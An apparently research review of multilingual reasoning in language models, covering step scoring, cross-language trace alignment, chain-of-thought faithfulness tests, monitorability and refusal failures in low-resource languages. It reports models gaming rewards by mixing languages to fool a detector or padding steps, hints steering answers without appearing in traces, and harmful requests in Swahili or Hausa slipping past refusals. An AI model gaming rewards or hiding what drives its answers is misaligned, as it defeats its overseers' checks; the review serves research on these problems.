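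All of these results are correlations. They come from more than 1,200 separate regressions (sixteen features in ten languages, for four models and two benchmarks), so some signs will reverse by chance. Each AIME regression draws on only 60 problems. People checked GPT-4o's labels on just two traces per language in French, Russian and Chinese, all from the easier benchmark, and their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4o 88% to 94% of the time. Nobody checked the labels in Swahili or Telugu, where the reversals appear.

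Some of the traces may not be in the language of the question, although the researchers report checking this with a language detector. One trace for a French question, printed in English translation, includes an explanation of what "10% de cette somme" means. That would be odd if the trace were written in French. Using autoencoders, the researchers also found language mixing in 90% of the Thai examples from MGSM-Rev2. So some of the apparent differences between languages are probably differences in how well the model understood the question when it reasoned in English.

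### Choosing among 32 traces

Ki and colleagues then used single features as the scorer in a best-of-32 test. These are the shares of AIME problems solved:

| Trace chosen by | DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B | DeepSeek-distilled 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.3% | 24.4% | 39.7% | 45.8% |
| Similar meaning to English trace | 20.0% | 29.7% | 42.2% | 46.9% |
| Similar structure to English trace | 20.4% | 29.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
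| Direct utility | 24.6% | 35.1% | 48.9% | 51.2% |
| Indirect utility | 22.8% | 34.2% | 50.5% | 54.9% |
| Pulling results together | 22.1% | 31.1% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 17.5% | 20.2% | 31.9% | 38.3% |

Choosing by direct utility gained 5 to 11 points over choosing at random, and these gains were statistically significant for all four models, while the gains from similarity to English were not. With 60 problems, however, a real gain can miss significance, so similar structure, which gained 8 points with Qwen3-4B, may still help. On MGSM-Rev2, most features did little better than chance, although similarity in meaning raised the smallest model's score from 36.9% to 43.0%.

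Direct utility may succeed partly because it counts the steps that lead to a stated final answer. A trace that loops until it runs out of tokens never states one, so it would score zero or close to it. Choosing by direct utility would then partly mean choosing a trace that finished, which a program can check with little computation. The researchers also used the same questions to pick the features and to test them, so the gains would probably shrink on new questions.

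They did not compare the features with a majority vote or a trained reward model, which a user would otherwise try. Direct utility also needs GPT-4o to label every step, or about 8,800 steps per question for 32 AIME traces averaging 275 steps each. For these reasons, it is hard to recommend as a practical scorer, but the evidence favours judging a step by whether it contributes to the answer over whether it resembles an English step.

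### Comparing the steps behind two correct answers

Testing the second possibility, that correct solutions take different steps in different languages, requires a way to compare traces. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, October 2026) introduced one. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, 500 problems from each of three benchmarks in seven languages. The benchmarks cover academic multiple choice, common-sense yes-or-no questions, and university science. The models wrote numbered steps in the language of the question. The researchers compared two traces only if both reached the correct answer and an LLM judge had accepted their reasoning as valid.

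Their method measures the similarity of every sentence in one trace to every sentence in the other. It rescales these similarities for each pair of languages, so that 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 is about as similar as a sentence gets to its own translation. It then combines the sentence scores into a similarity $A_{ij}$ between step $i$ of one trace and step $j$ of the other.

Here is an invented pair. Four pens cost 3 euros each and two books cost 5 euros each, and the question asks for the total. The English trace starts with the pens and the Spanish one with the books:

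| | Spanish 1: the books cost 10 | Spanish 2: the pens cost 12 | Spanish 3: the total is 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1: the pens cost 12 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| English 2: the books cost 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| English 3: the total is 22 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The step-alignment score $S$ takes the best match for each step and averages these in both directions:

$$p = \frac{1}{t_a}\sum_i \max_j A_{ij}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{t_b}\sum_j \max_i A_{ij}, \qquad S = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

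where $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the numbers of steps. In the example the best matches are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 in both directions, so $S = 0.87$. The changed order costs nothing. If the Spanish trace left out its step about the pens, the first English step would have no good match and $S$ would fall to 0.73.

The order score $\tau$ measures how far the steps in one trace and their matches in the other come in the same order. It is the share of step pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so it runs from −1 for reversed steps to 1 for the same order. In the example, two of the three pairs keep their order and one swaps, which gives $(2 - 1)/3 \approx 0.33$. The actual score is 0.34 because it spreads each step over several possible matches, in proportion to the cube of their similarity.

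The whole-text score $H$ is simpler. An embedding model turns each trace into one vector, and $H$ is the cosine of the angle between the two. This is the usual way to check whether two long responses agree, but it has no notion of a step. The researchers compared the three scores on an English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop, set against altered Chinese versions:

| Chinese version | $S$ | $\tau$ | $H$ |
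|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Steps in reverse order | 0.86 | −0.96 | 0.83 |
| One step left out | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| General claims in place of dates | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning about something else | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The whole-text score barely changes when the steps are reversed or one is missing. The first row shows that a direct translation can score 0.83 rather than 1 on step alignment.

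### How far correct traces diverge

Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, average scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 for whole-text similarity, 0.50 to 0.63 for step alignment and 0.31 to 0.47 for order. The absolute values depend on the embedding model, so Sun and colleagues rely more on rankings. Of the trace pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity, 52% to 67% were not in the top quarter for step alignment. That share would be 0% if the two scores ranked the pairs identically and 75% if they were unrelated, so whole-text similarity is a rather poor predictor of how well the steps align.

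Some of this divergence is unrelated to language, since rewording a question may also change the steps a model takes. To measure this effect, the researchers had two of the models answer paraphrased English questions and compared the traces with those for the original English wording. Step alignment was 0.090 higher between two English traces than between an English trace and one in another language. The gap was positive for both models on all three benchmarks, ranging from 0.041 to 0.136, or from 0.046 to 0.124 after correcting for a small bias in the rescaling.

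Changing the language therefore changes the steps. But the two English traces averaged only 0.59 to 0.70, against 0.51 to 0.58 across languages. If 0.83 is near a realistic ceiling, a good part of the divergence would exist without any change of language, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to "Hindi reasoning" or "Chinese reasoning".

Bilingual readers, who saw no scores, then rated the reasoning in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish trace pairs from Claude Opus 4.6 as the same, partially different or substantially different. Their ratings correlated with step alignment at 0.37 for Chinese and 0.44 for Spanish, and with whole-text similarity at −0.07 and 0.03. The differences they saw in pairs with low alignment were usually missing content, a coarser or finer division into steps, or a different order, and rarely just wording. The samples are small and the readers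 agreed with each other only moderately, but the contrast between the two scores held in both languages.

A general LLM judge was not an obvious substitute for those readers. GPT-5.6 received the same instructions for the English–Chinese pairs and never used the "substantially different" rating. Its ratings correlated with the readers' ratings at 0.24, compared with 0.42 for step alignment on the same items, though the two estimates are too uncertain to rank firmly.

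Sun and colleagues say that a low score means "divergence, not failure". In one science problem, a Hindi and a Russian trace both correctly find a gas's original pressure. The Hindi trace starts by finding the volume, while the Russian one lists the data first, and the pair scores 0.27. High scores can be misleading too. Asked whether Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency, Claude Opus 4.6 said no in all seven languages, because it took "European" to mean an EU or pan-European body. The benchmark's answer is yes, but the step-alignment score was 0.76, well above the average for correct pairs.

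Low step alignment can still help decide which pairs to review. Among 11,401 English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs whose answers matched, 225 shared a wrong answer, an error that comparing answers cannot reveal. Reviewing the quarter of pairs with the lowest step alignment would find 44% of these, compared with 29% for whole-text similarity and 25% for a random quarter. Most of the benefit seems to come from low alignment being more common on hard questions, because the difference in alignment between right and wrong pairs largely disappears when the questions are equally hard.

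### Training models to resemble an English solution

Several developers have nevertheless built resemblance to English into their rewards, with good results. Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*, had a strong model write English reference solutions and trained smaller models in eight other languages to match them. The reward is

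$$R = (R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{reasoning}}) \times f$$

where $f$ is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 if not. The answer part is a COMET score, which treats the model's answer as a translation of the English one. The reasoning part adds two cosine similarities to the English reasoning, one for the trace as written and one for its machine translation into English. The second is there in case the embedding model handles the language badly, and the first in case the translator does.

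These are average scores over four multilingual benchmarks:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 51.2 | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuning on translated responses | 53.0 | 76.0 |
| PPO with a multilingual reward model | 52.0 | 74.9 |
| Resemblance to English reference | 59.6 | 80.2 |

On MGSM, Llama's gap between English and the other training languages shrank from about 12 points to 2. Both models also improved in six languages outside the training set, including Swahili and Bengali.

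This is a large gain, but the experiment does not show how much of it comes from resembling English reasoning, because no run rewarded the answer alone. The PPO run differs in its algorithm as well as its reward, and a general reward model is a weak baseline on problems with known answers. The closest evidence is a comparison of reasoning rewards for Llama with the answer reward fixed. Scoring the reasoning with COMET gave an average of 53.1, while scoring it with a single embedding similarity gave 57.7 or 58.0. The choice of reasoning reward therefore matters a good deal, but a run that rewarded only the answer might have done about as well.

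The reward is also a weak signal of reasoning quality. It is a cosine between whole traces, which is close to the whole-text score that did not track bilingual readers' judgments. In Sun and colleagues' English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs, that score's median was 0.814 when exactly one answer was correct, only slightly below the 0.837 when both were. Reinforcement learning can exploit small differences, so the signal has some value, but a model could raise its reward by sounding more like the reference without reasoning any better.

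*Gained in Translation* (Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) uses the English solution differently. The model writes eight responses to a question, and GPT-4o-mini compares them in pairs, choosing the one closer in meaning to the English solution. A response that wins five of its seven comparisons scores $5/7 \approx 0.71$. It also gets one point each for a correct answer, the right format and the right language. The comparisons are meant to give the model something to learn from in languages where it almost never reaches the right answer, because one wrong response can still be closer to the English solution than another.

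They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 languages, with and without the judge:

| Reward | School maths (MGSM) | Harder maths (MT-Math100) | Reading (Belebele) | Knowledge (Global MMLU Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, format and language | 65.3% | 44.5% | 68.2% | 53.2% |
| The same, plus the judge | 72.5% | 56.8% | 67.5% | 50.8% |

The judge helped a lot in maths, the subject of the training problems, and slightly hurt results in the other two subjects. This comparison is better than the one in Faisal and colleagues because both runs used the same reward for correct answers. It still doesn't isolate the effect of resemblance to the English solution, since a judge might help without any reference. In a separate comparison, the model trained with a judge averaged 64.6% when the judge had the English solution as a reference and 63.5% when it didn't, so the solution itself may have added only about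 a point.

Sutawika and colleagues also tested the judge directly by swapping the answers attached to reasoning from right and wrong responses. When both answers were wrong, the judge chose the reasoning from a right response 59.9% of the time with the English reference and 46.5% without it. When both answers were right, the reference lowered the judge's accuracy from 81.1% to 77.2%. One possible reason is that correct solutions legitimately differ from the reference, so closeness to it distracts the judge when the answers don't help distinguish good reasoning from bad. The pattern suggests that an English reference is most useful while a model is still failing, and may get in the way later.

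Models can also game these rewards. M-Thinker, a 2026 model, was trained with one reward for thinking in the question's language and another for agreeing with its English reasoning. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker's reasoning often mixes in Chinese and English words. The paper's explanation is that the model reasons in its stronger languages to score well on alignment, and adds just enough of the target language to pass a coarse detector. The paper proposes a competing method and relies largely on examples, including a nearly unreadable Thai trace, but a tester can easily look for the same behaviour. Sutawika and colleagues found a simpler case, in which a reward proportional to the share of target-language text led the model to write very short responses. They switched to a pass mark of 70%.

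### Leaving room for other routes

A developer can use English as a guide without prescribing the reasoning steps. *Align to the Pivot* (2026) has the model translate a question into English and answer both versions, then gives a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0.1 if they differ. The solution in the target language can use any steps. But if the English answer is wrong, the reward teaches the model to repeat the error.

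Other developers train models without an English solution. In a comparison of six recent training methods, *AdaMame* lists only M-Thinker and Sutawika and colleagues' method as needing English reference traces. The other four reward correct answers and properties such as format and language, and one of them also rewards variety in the language of reasoning.

The language a model reasons in is separate from the steps it takes. Dobler and colleagues gave a bonus for writing in English, not for copying an English solution, and the advantage they found doesn't show which steps are best. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, by contrast, argue that the trace is part of the product for Greek users, so English reasoning they can't follow is a defect. A Greek trace could meet that need with exactly the same steps as an English one.

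On present evidence, the case for language-specific standards is weaker than Ki and colleagues suggest. Their clearest reversals occur where the models understand the question worst and where nobody had checked the labels. Misreading could explain those reversals even if Swahili and Telugu don't need a different kind of reasoning. The case against rewarding resemblance is stronger, because it depends only on the fact that correct solutions vary, even within English. Rewarding resemblance looks defensible as a temporary aid for a model that seldom gets a right answer, provided most of the reward still depends on the correct answer. But using resemblance to define a good step would penalise the Russian trace for listing its data first.

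To test for this directly, someone with an English-trained step judge can collect correct solutions in the target language whose steps bilingual readers have approved, measure how closely each aligns with a correct English solution to the same problem, and compare alignment with the judge's scores. Because every solution is sound, a judge whose scores fall as alignment falls is partly scoring resemblance to English. The same comparison between pairs of English solutions shows how much of the effect is a general penalty on unfamiliar routes. Sun and colleagues warn against using their alignment scores as a training target, since traces can come to agree without the reasoning improving, but this test uses alignment only to examine a judge.

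## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer

A trace can be correct at every step and still be unfaithful. Suppose the pencil question from the first section was in a model's training data, and the model recalls that the answer is 7. It may still write out the correct arithmetic, even though it would have answered 7 whatever the steps were. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

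The usual test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of English multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% on algebra word problems.

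Larger models mostly relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on its trace when it can't do the task without it. They also warn that nobody can independently observe how the model actually reaches its answer, so passing these tests doesn't prove that a trace is faithful.

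Each way of editing a trace tests something different, as the pencil example shows:

| Edit | Answer that the edited text leads to | What it shows if the model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole trace | None | The model needs the trace to get 7 |
| Change step 2 to 36 − 8 = 24 and let the model write the rest | 6 | The later steps build on step 2 |
| Change the last line to "Each child gets 9 pencils" | 9 | The model takes its answer from the last line |

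### A false number in eleven languages

In October 2025, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) applied these tests to the 11 languages of MGSM. It covers six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 models. A prefix made each model reason in the language of the question. The researchers then either removed a third of the trace (the first, middle or last) or changed a number in its last sentence. This is how often each model's answer matched the false number:

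| Model | English | German | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 46% | 61% | 69% | 28% | 22% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 53% | 51% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 28% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 60% | 40% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 33% | 38% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
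| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 4% | 20% |

In the most striking result, R1-Qwen-32B copied the false number 12% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili. The paper concludes that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English, but the table only partly supports this. Only two of the eight models, R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B, copied the number less often in English than in any of the other 10 languages, and the three smallest models copied it more often in English than in Swahili.

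The Qwen3 models almost never copied the false number. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the test questions in training. But removing the last third of the trace cut Qwen3-14B's English accuracy from 95% to about 20%, and a model that had memorised the answers should have lost less accuracy. Perhaps Qwen3-14B went on reasoning after the cut instead of answering, which would count as an error. Anyone repeating the test should read some of the outputs to check for this before interpreting the drop.

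For most of the DeepSeek models, putting a wrong number in the last sentence of the reasoning did more harm than removing the ending. In German, R1-Qwen-32B lost 57 points with the wrong number and 30 with the last third removed. So the model could often finish the problem from the first two thirds, but it gave the wrong answer when the reasoning ended with one. This shows that the answer depended on the last line, but it is little evidence of whether the earlier steps mattered.

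### Why the size of a drop misleads

The study also reports how far accuracy fell. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy with the original trace and $A_1$ the accuracy with the edited one. The absolute and relative drops are

$$D_{\text{abs}} = A_0 - A_1, \qquad D_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

When the last number in the reasoning trace was replaced with a false one, R1-Qwen-14B's accuracy fell from 76% to 15% in German and from 25% to 5% in Swahili. The absolute drop is three times as large in German (61 points against 20), but the relative drops are nearly the same, at 80% in German and 81% in Swahili. Because the model solved only a quarter of the Swahili questions to begin with, its accuracy there couldn't fall by more than 25 points, however much its answers depended on the trace.

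Relative drops are also unstable when a model starts with few correct answers. R1-Qwen-7B solved about 5% of the Swahili questions, or 12 out of 250, so a single question changes its relative drop by about 8 percentage points. Any error in the starting accuracy also distorts the relative drop. For R1-Qwen-32B in Telugu, the starting accuracy calculated from the reported drops is about 18%, but another table in the paper gives 45%.

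Neither measure counts a change from one wrong answer to another, and in Swahili most of the smaller models' answers are wrong to begin with. It is better to count every changed answer and report the results separately for answers that were originally right and those that were originally wrong.

### Giving a question another language's trace

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had R1-Qwen-14B answer MGSM questions in one language using the trace it had written for the same question in another. Without the swap, the model solved 88% of the Chinese questions and 28% of the Telugu ones. Chinese accuracy fell to 40% with the Telugu traces, and Telugu accuracy rose to 87% with the Chinese traces.

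The fall in Chinese is good evidence that the trace affects the answer, because the model followed bad reasoning on questions it could otherwise solve. The rise in Telugu is weaker evidence, because a Chinese trace usually ends by stating the result and the model may have just copied it. Deleting every statement of the final result from the borrowed traces would show how much the reasoning steps contribute.

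The language of the question also affected accuracy. The same Telugu traces gave 40% accuracy with Chinese questions and 28% with Telugu ones, and Swahili traces gave 33% with English questions and 26% with Swahili ones. A model that understands the question can apparently repair some of a bad trace. Translating Swahili or Telugu traces into English before swapping them usually raised accuracy, which suggests that the model has trouble reading reasoning in these languages as well as writing it.

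### Can the model answer without the trace?

A model may depend on its Swahili trace because it cannot solve the problem any other way. To find out, the tester can ask for an answer with less and less of the trace. The same four researchers did this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cutting MGSM traces at every tenth of their length. If $a(r)$ is the accuracy with a share $r$ of the trace, their summary score is the average over all cuts:

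$$\text{AUTC} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,dr$$

Accuracy was already around 20% with no reasoning trace in languages such as English, French and Chinese. For R1-Qwen-32B, the average over all cuts was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. On the harder AIME problems, it was 0.18 in English and 0.01 in Swahili, so the model could rarely answer early in either language. The researchers conclude that models do more of their reasoning internally in high-resource languages, at least on easy problems.

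The Swahili score would be lower even if correct answers emerged equally early, because the model ends up answering fewer Swahili questions correctly. In the earlier study, the same model solved 96% of the English questions and 49% of the Swahili ones with full traces. Dividing each language's score by its accuracy gives about 0.78 in both. This check is rough, since the two studies may have counted attempts differently, but it is a reason not to treat the raw gap as a difference in internal reasoning.

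Some of the answers given without a trace probably came from memory. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly without a trace at least once in ten attempts and changed one number in each so that the answer should change. Without a trace, R1-Qwen-32B still gave the old answer on 32% of the English questions and 37% of the Swahili ones. These are upper limits on how often it answered from memory, because about 10% of the edited questions had the same answer as before.

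### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly in *The Reliance Hypothesis*. They reasoned that for factual questions, a model should need its trace more in a low-resource language, because it knows fewer facts in that language. For questions whose answer has to be computed, it should need the trace in every language. They gave four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Half of the subjects, such as world religions, mainly required knowledge, and the other half were mathematics and logic.

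In one test, a second model replaced a word in the trace with its opposite. The researchers then measured how much less likely the model became to give its original answer $a$:

$$\Delta = \log P(a \mid x, c) - \log P(a \mid x, c')$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the original trace and $c'$ is the edited one. On knowledge questions, $\Delta$ rose by 0.16 on average for every tenfold decrease in the text available in the language, but it hardly changed on reasoning questions.

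The edit made 4% of the knowledge answers in English and 35% in Yoruba noticeably less probable. Most of these drops did not change the answer. On world religions, the edit changed 2% of answers in English and about 10% in Yoruba.

These results support the idea that models rely on the trace for what they can't recall. They also help explain the table of false numbers. School maths has to be computed, so small models may need the trace in every language, while the larger DeepSeek models can do more of the English problems without it.

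The Yoruba evidence is thin, however. The models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, and 31% of those answers were correct, compared with 25% for guessing. Restricting the analysis to combinations of model, subject and language with at least 30 usable answers shrank the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions from 0.17 to 0.04, which could be due to chance. The word-swapping model also changed more than one word in a third of the English traces and nearly half of the Yoruba ones. The difference held up much better in a test that avoided this problem by replacing the whole trace with dots.

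A model's low confidence in an answer doesn't reliably show that the answer depends on the trace. The models depended on the trace more in languages where they were less confident, but within a language, Resck and colleagues found practically no link between confidence and dependence.

If a model needs its written trace to reach an answer, its reasoning has to appear in the text, which helps people who read traces to check the model's behaviour. But this dependence doesn't make the reasoning any better, and a model can rely on a Yoruba trace and still give an answer that is little better than a guess.

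### Planting a hint

A hint test changes the question instead of the trace. The tester adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model had not picked, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to B. If the trace doesn't mention the professor, the tester counts it as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test in English on three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces failed it with every model, question set and type of hint.

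They argue that many of these traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A hint can steer the reasoning towards B without appearing in it, and their causal analysis found that unmentioned hints did affect answers partly through the trace. Sampling more traces also helped with the professor hint, which Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who reads only one trace could still easily miss the hint. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, even though 87% of traces would leave it out. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

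The result also depends on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) therefore recommends describing the classifier with every result, including the full prompt if it is an LLM judge.

Resck and colleagues note that researchers have started to run hint tests in several languages. Using more than one language adds two difficulties. First, a keyword search for "professor" misses a Swahili trace that contains "profesa", and an LLM judge may read Swahili poorly, so bilingual readers need to check a sample in each language. Second, the test counts only the cases in which the answer switched, and a model that is less confident in its Swahili answers may switch on a wider range of questions.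 The rates at which traces mention the hint would then cover different questions in each language. The tester should report how often the answer switched in each language, and also compare the rates on the questions where it switched in both.

### Traces that the reader can't read

A monitor can't use a trace it can't follow, even if the trace drives the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an LLM judge to score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace unaided, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility, the same as gibberish. In one example, a question about a right-angled triangle is in English, and the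 complete, correct reasoning in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% of the maximum legibility score on hard benchmarks. The judge rarely found a foreign language, apart from DeepSeek-R1's occasional switches to Chinese. Scores could be much lower for questions in other languages. The model that almost always reasoned in English when Qi and colleagues questioned it in French would score close to 0. In a small medical example from *HealMed* (2026), all seven visible traces for Thai questions were in English, so each would also score 0.

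The case for the rule is that the user is often the first, and perhaps only, person to read the trace. A Thai patient who reads no English can't check English reasoning about a diagnosis. Emmons and colleagues add that a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly.

But many monitors are people or systems other than the user, such as a safety team or another model, that may read English better than Thai and so find the English trace easier to check. The rule also pressures developers to make models reason in the user's language, which makes them somewhat less accurate. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not work for translation tasks or for models with one dominant reasoning language, and say that a later version could accept any high-resource language. They also advise against training models on either score.

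Two legibility scores would be more informative than one, with one for the user and one for the monitor that will read the trace. An English trace for a Thai question could score 0 for the user and 4 for the monitor. A translation can help the user, but it may correct a wrong step without any sign of the change. Even if traces are readable in every language, readers may not all get the same account, because Sun and colleagues found that the supporting steps for the same answer vary with the language.

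Neither legibility nor coverage shows that the model used the trace. The recalled answer to the pencil question would score 4 on both. Emmons and colleagues try to limit this problem by scoring only correct answers to hard questions, which a model is unlikely to solve without writing out its reasoning. That filter may leave very few traces to score in a low-resource language.

### Do English step labels make traces faithful elsewhere?

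No study found so far has linked training on English step labels to faithfulness in other languages. The closest work is *Learn Globally, Speak Locally*, which rewards steps in the target language for resembling those of a reference solution. It measures accuracy and the language of the trace, and for factual questions it also has a judge compare the trace with a reference trace. None of these measures shows whether changing the model's steps would change its answer.

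Other studies use "faithful" to mean that a text agrees with a source document. This doesn't show whether the reasoning drives the answer, because a trace can agree with its source and still have no effect on the answer. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) found that judges of this kind of faithfulness often did best across all its test languages when trained on English data. *GRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer from a given text. When it rewarded only the answers, the smallest model became more accurate, but the faithfulness of its steps to the text fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each step improved both accuracy and faithfulness.

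Step rewards could also make traces less faithful. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that models learned to collect the reward by writing steps that were correct but added no information, and introduces a penalty for such steps. A step judge trained on English that gives high scores to this padding in Swahili would encourage it there too, and the traces would look better while affecting the answers less.

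## Safety behaviour in low-resource languages

Developers mostly use English examples to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Some evidence suggests that the refusals should carry over to other languages. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests in several languages and compared the models' internal activity layer by layer. Requests in the same language looked most alike in the early and late layers, while requests with the same meaning looked most alike in the middle layers. If training ties refusal to the meaning of a request, a model that understands Swahili should refuse dangerous requests in Swahili too.

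Researchers test this with parallel harmful requests. MultiJail, a common test set, has 315 of them in each of ten languages, and native speakers checked the translations. An LLM judge, usually GPT-4o, classes each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid. A reply is invalid if it isn't natural language or has nothing to do with the request. Several studies then combine two of these counts into one failure rate, which they call the attack success rate:

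$$F = \frac{n_{\text{unsafe}} + n_{\text{invalid}}}{n}$$

Garbled replies should be counted separately from harmful ones, because a garbled reply is useless but doesn't help someone planning harm. The test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero on harmful ones.

A study's failure rate can depend heavily on how it counts garbled replies. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, count them as failures and report a 99.0% failure rate for Qwen2.5-7B on MultiJail in Swahili. Yang and colleagues report 56% for the same model. Their rounded figures suggest that they used only about 100 requests, but sampling error would then be about 5 points, far less than the 43-point difference. In English the two studies nearly agree, at 7.3% and 4.0%. The most likely explanation is that they counted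 garbled replies differently, since this model produces many of them in Swahili.

### From GPT-4 to 2026

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed for up to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with under 15% in high-resource ones. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

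The gap persists, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records. The review found few safety tests for African languages, and most tests in other languages are translations from English, which leave out local dangers. In one of the studies, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered Hausa speakers with claims that toxic local products were safe for people. A test translated from English would be unlikely to cover those products.

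Most of the 2026 measurements below come from open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. These are Qin and colleagues' failure rates on MultiJail, before any extra safety training:

| Language | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Italian | 14.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% | 5.4% |
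| Thai | 9.5% | 6.7% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| Bengali | 22.2% | 34.9% | 14.0% | 49.5% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 15.6% | 39.4% | 9.5% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 99.0% | 69.5% | 32.1% |

Whether a language is classed as low-resource predicts little about how often models fail here. Qin and colleagues put Bengali, Javanese and Swahili in that class, but Qwen3-8B fails 95% of the time in Swahili and 20% in Javanese. Llama-3 does worse in Italian than in Bengali, and Llama-2 does worse in Thai than in Swahili.

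### Why Swahili and not Javanese?

Many of the Qwen models' failures in Swahili are probably garbled text. Qin and colleagues count invalid and unsafe replies separately only for the models they had trained further. After one version of that training, Qwen3-8B still failed on 67.6% of the Swahili requests, giving invalid replies to 61.0% and unsafe replies to 6.7%. They report that this pattern occurs only with the Qwen models in Swahili, and that unsafe replies dominate elsewhere. Llama-3's lower failure rate of 69.5% is therefore much more worrying than Qwen3's 94.9%.

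In one example, a Swahili user asks for help with prostituting a relative. Before the extra training, Qwen3-8B reasons in English that the user wants to know about wedding contributions, then writes a Swahili reply that repeats the same few words. Qin and colleagues label this reasoning unsafe, but it looks more like the misread questions that Kang and colleagues found in maths. After the extra training, the model's reasoning recognises the request as harmful, but the Swahili reply is still incoherent. The training therefore fixed the model's trouble understanding Swahili but not its trouble writing it.

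General test scores also suggest that writing is the main problem. On a multiple-choice exam in Swahili, which requires hardly any writing, Qwen3-8B scored 42.7% and Llama-3 scored 36.4%. Qwen3 therefore seems to understand Swahili at least as well as Llama-3 does.

Nobody has tested why Qwen3 performs so much better in Javanese than in Swahili. One possibility is that Javanese benefits from its similarity to Indonesian, in which the model scored 70.7% on the same exam, while Swahili has no close relative with as much training text. Another model, Gemma-2-9B, did handle Swahili well in a test described below, refusing 86.2% of harmful requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones.

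### A commercial model in four West African languages

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests in each language. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers.

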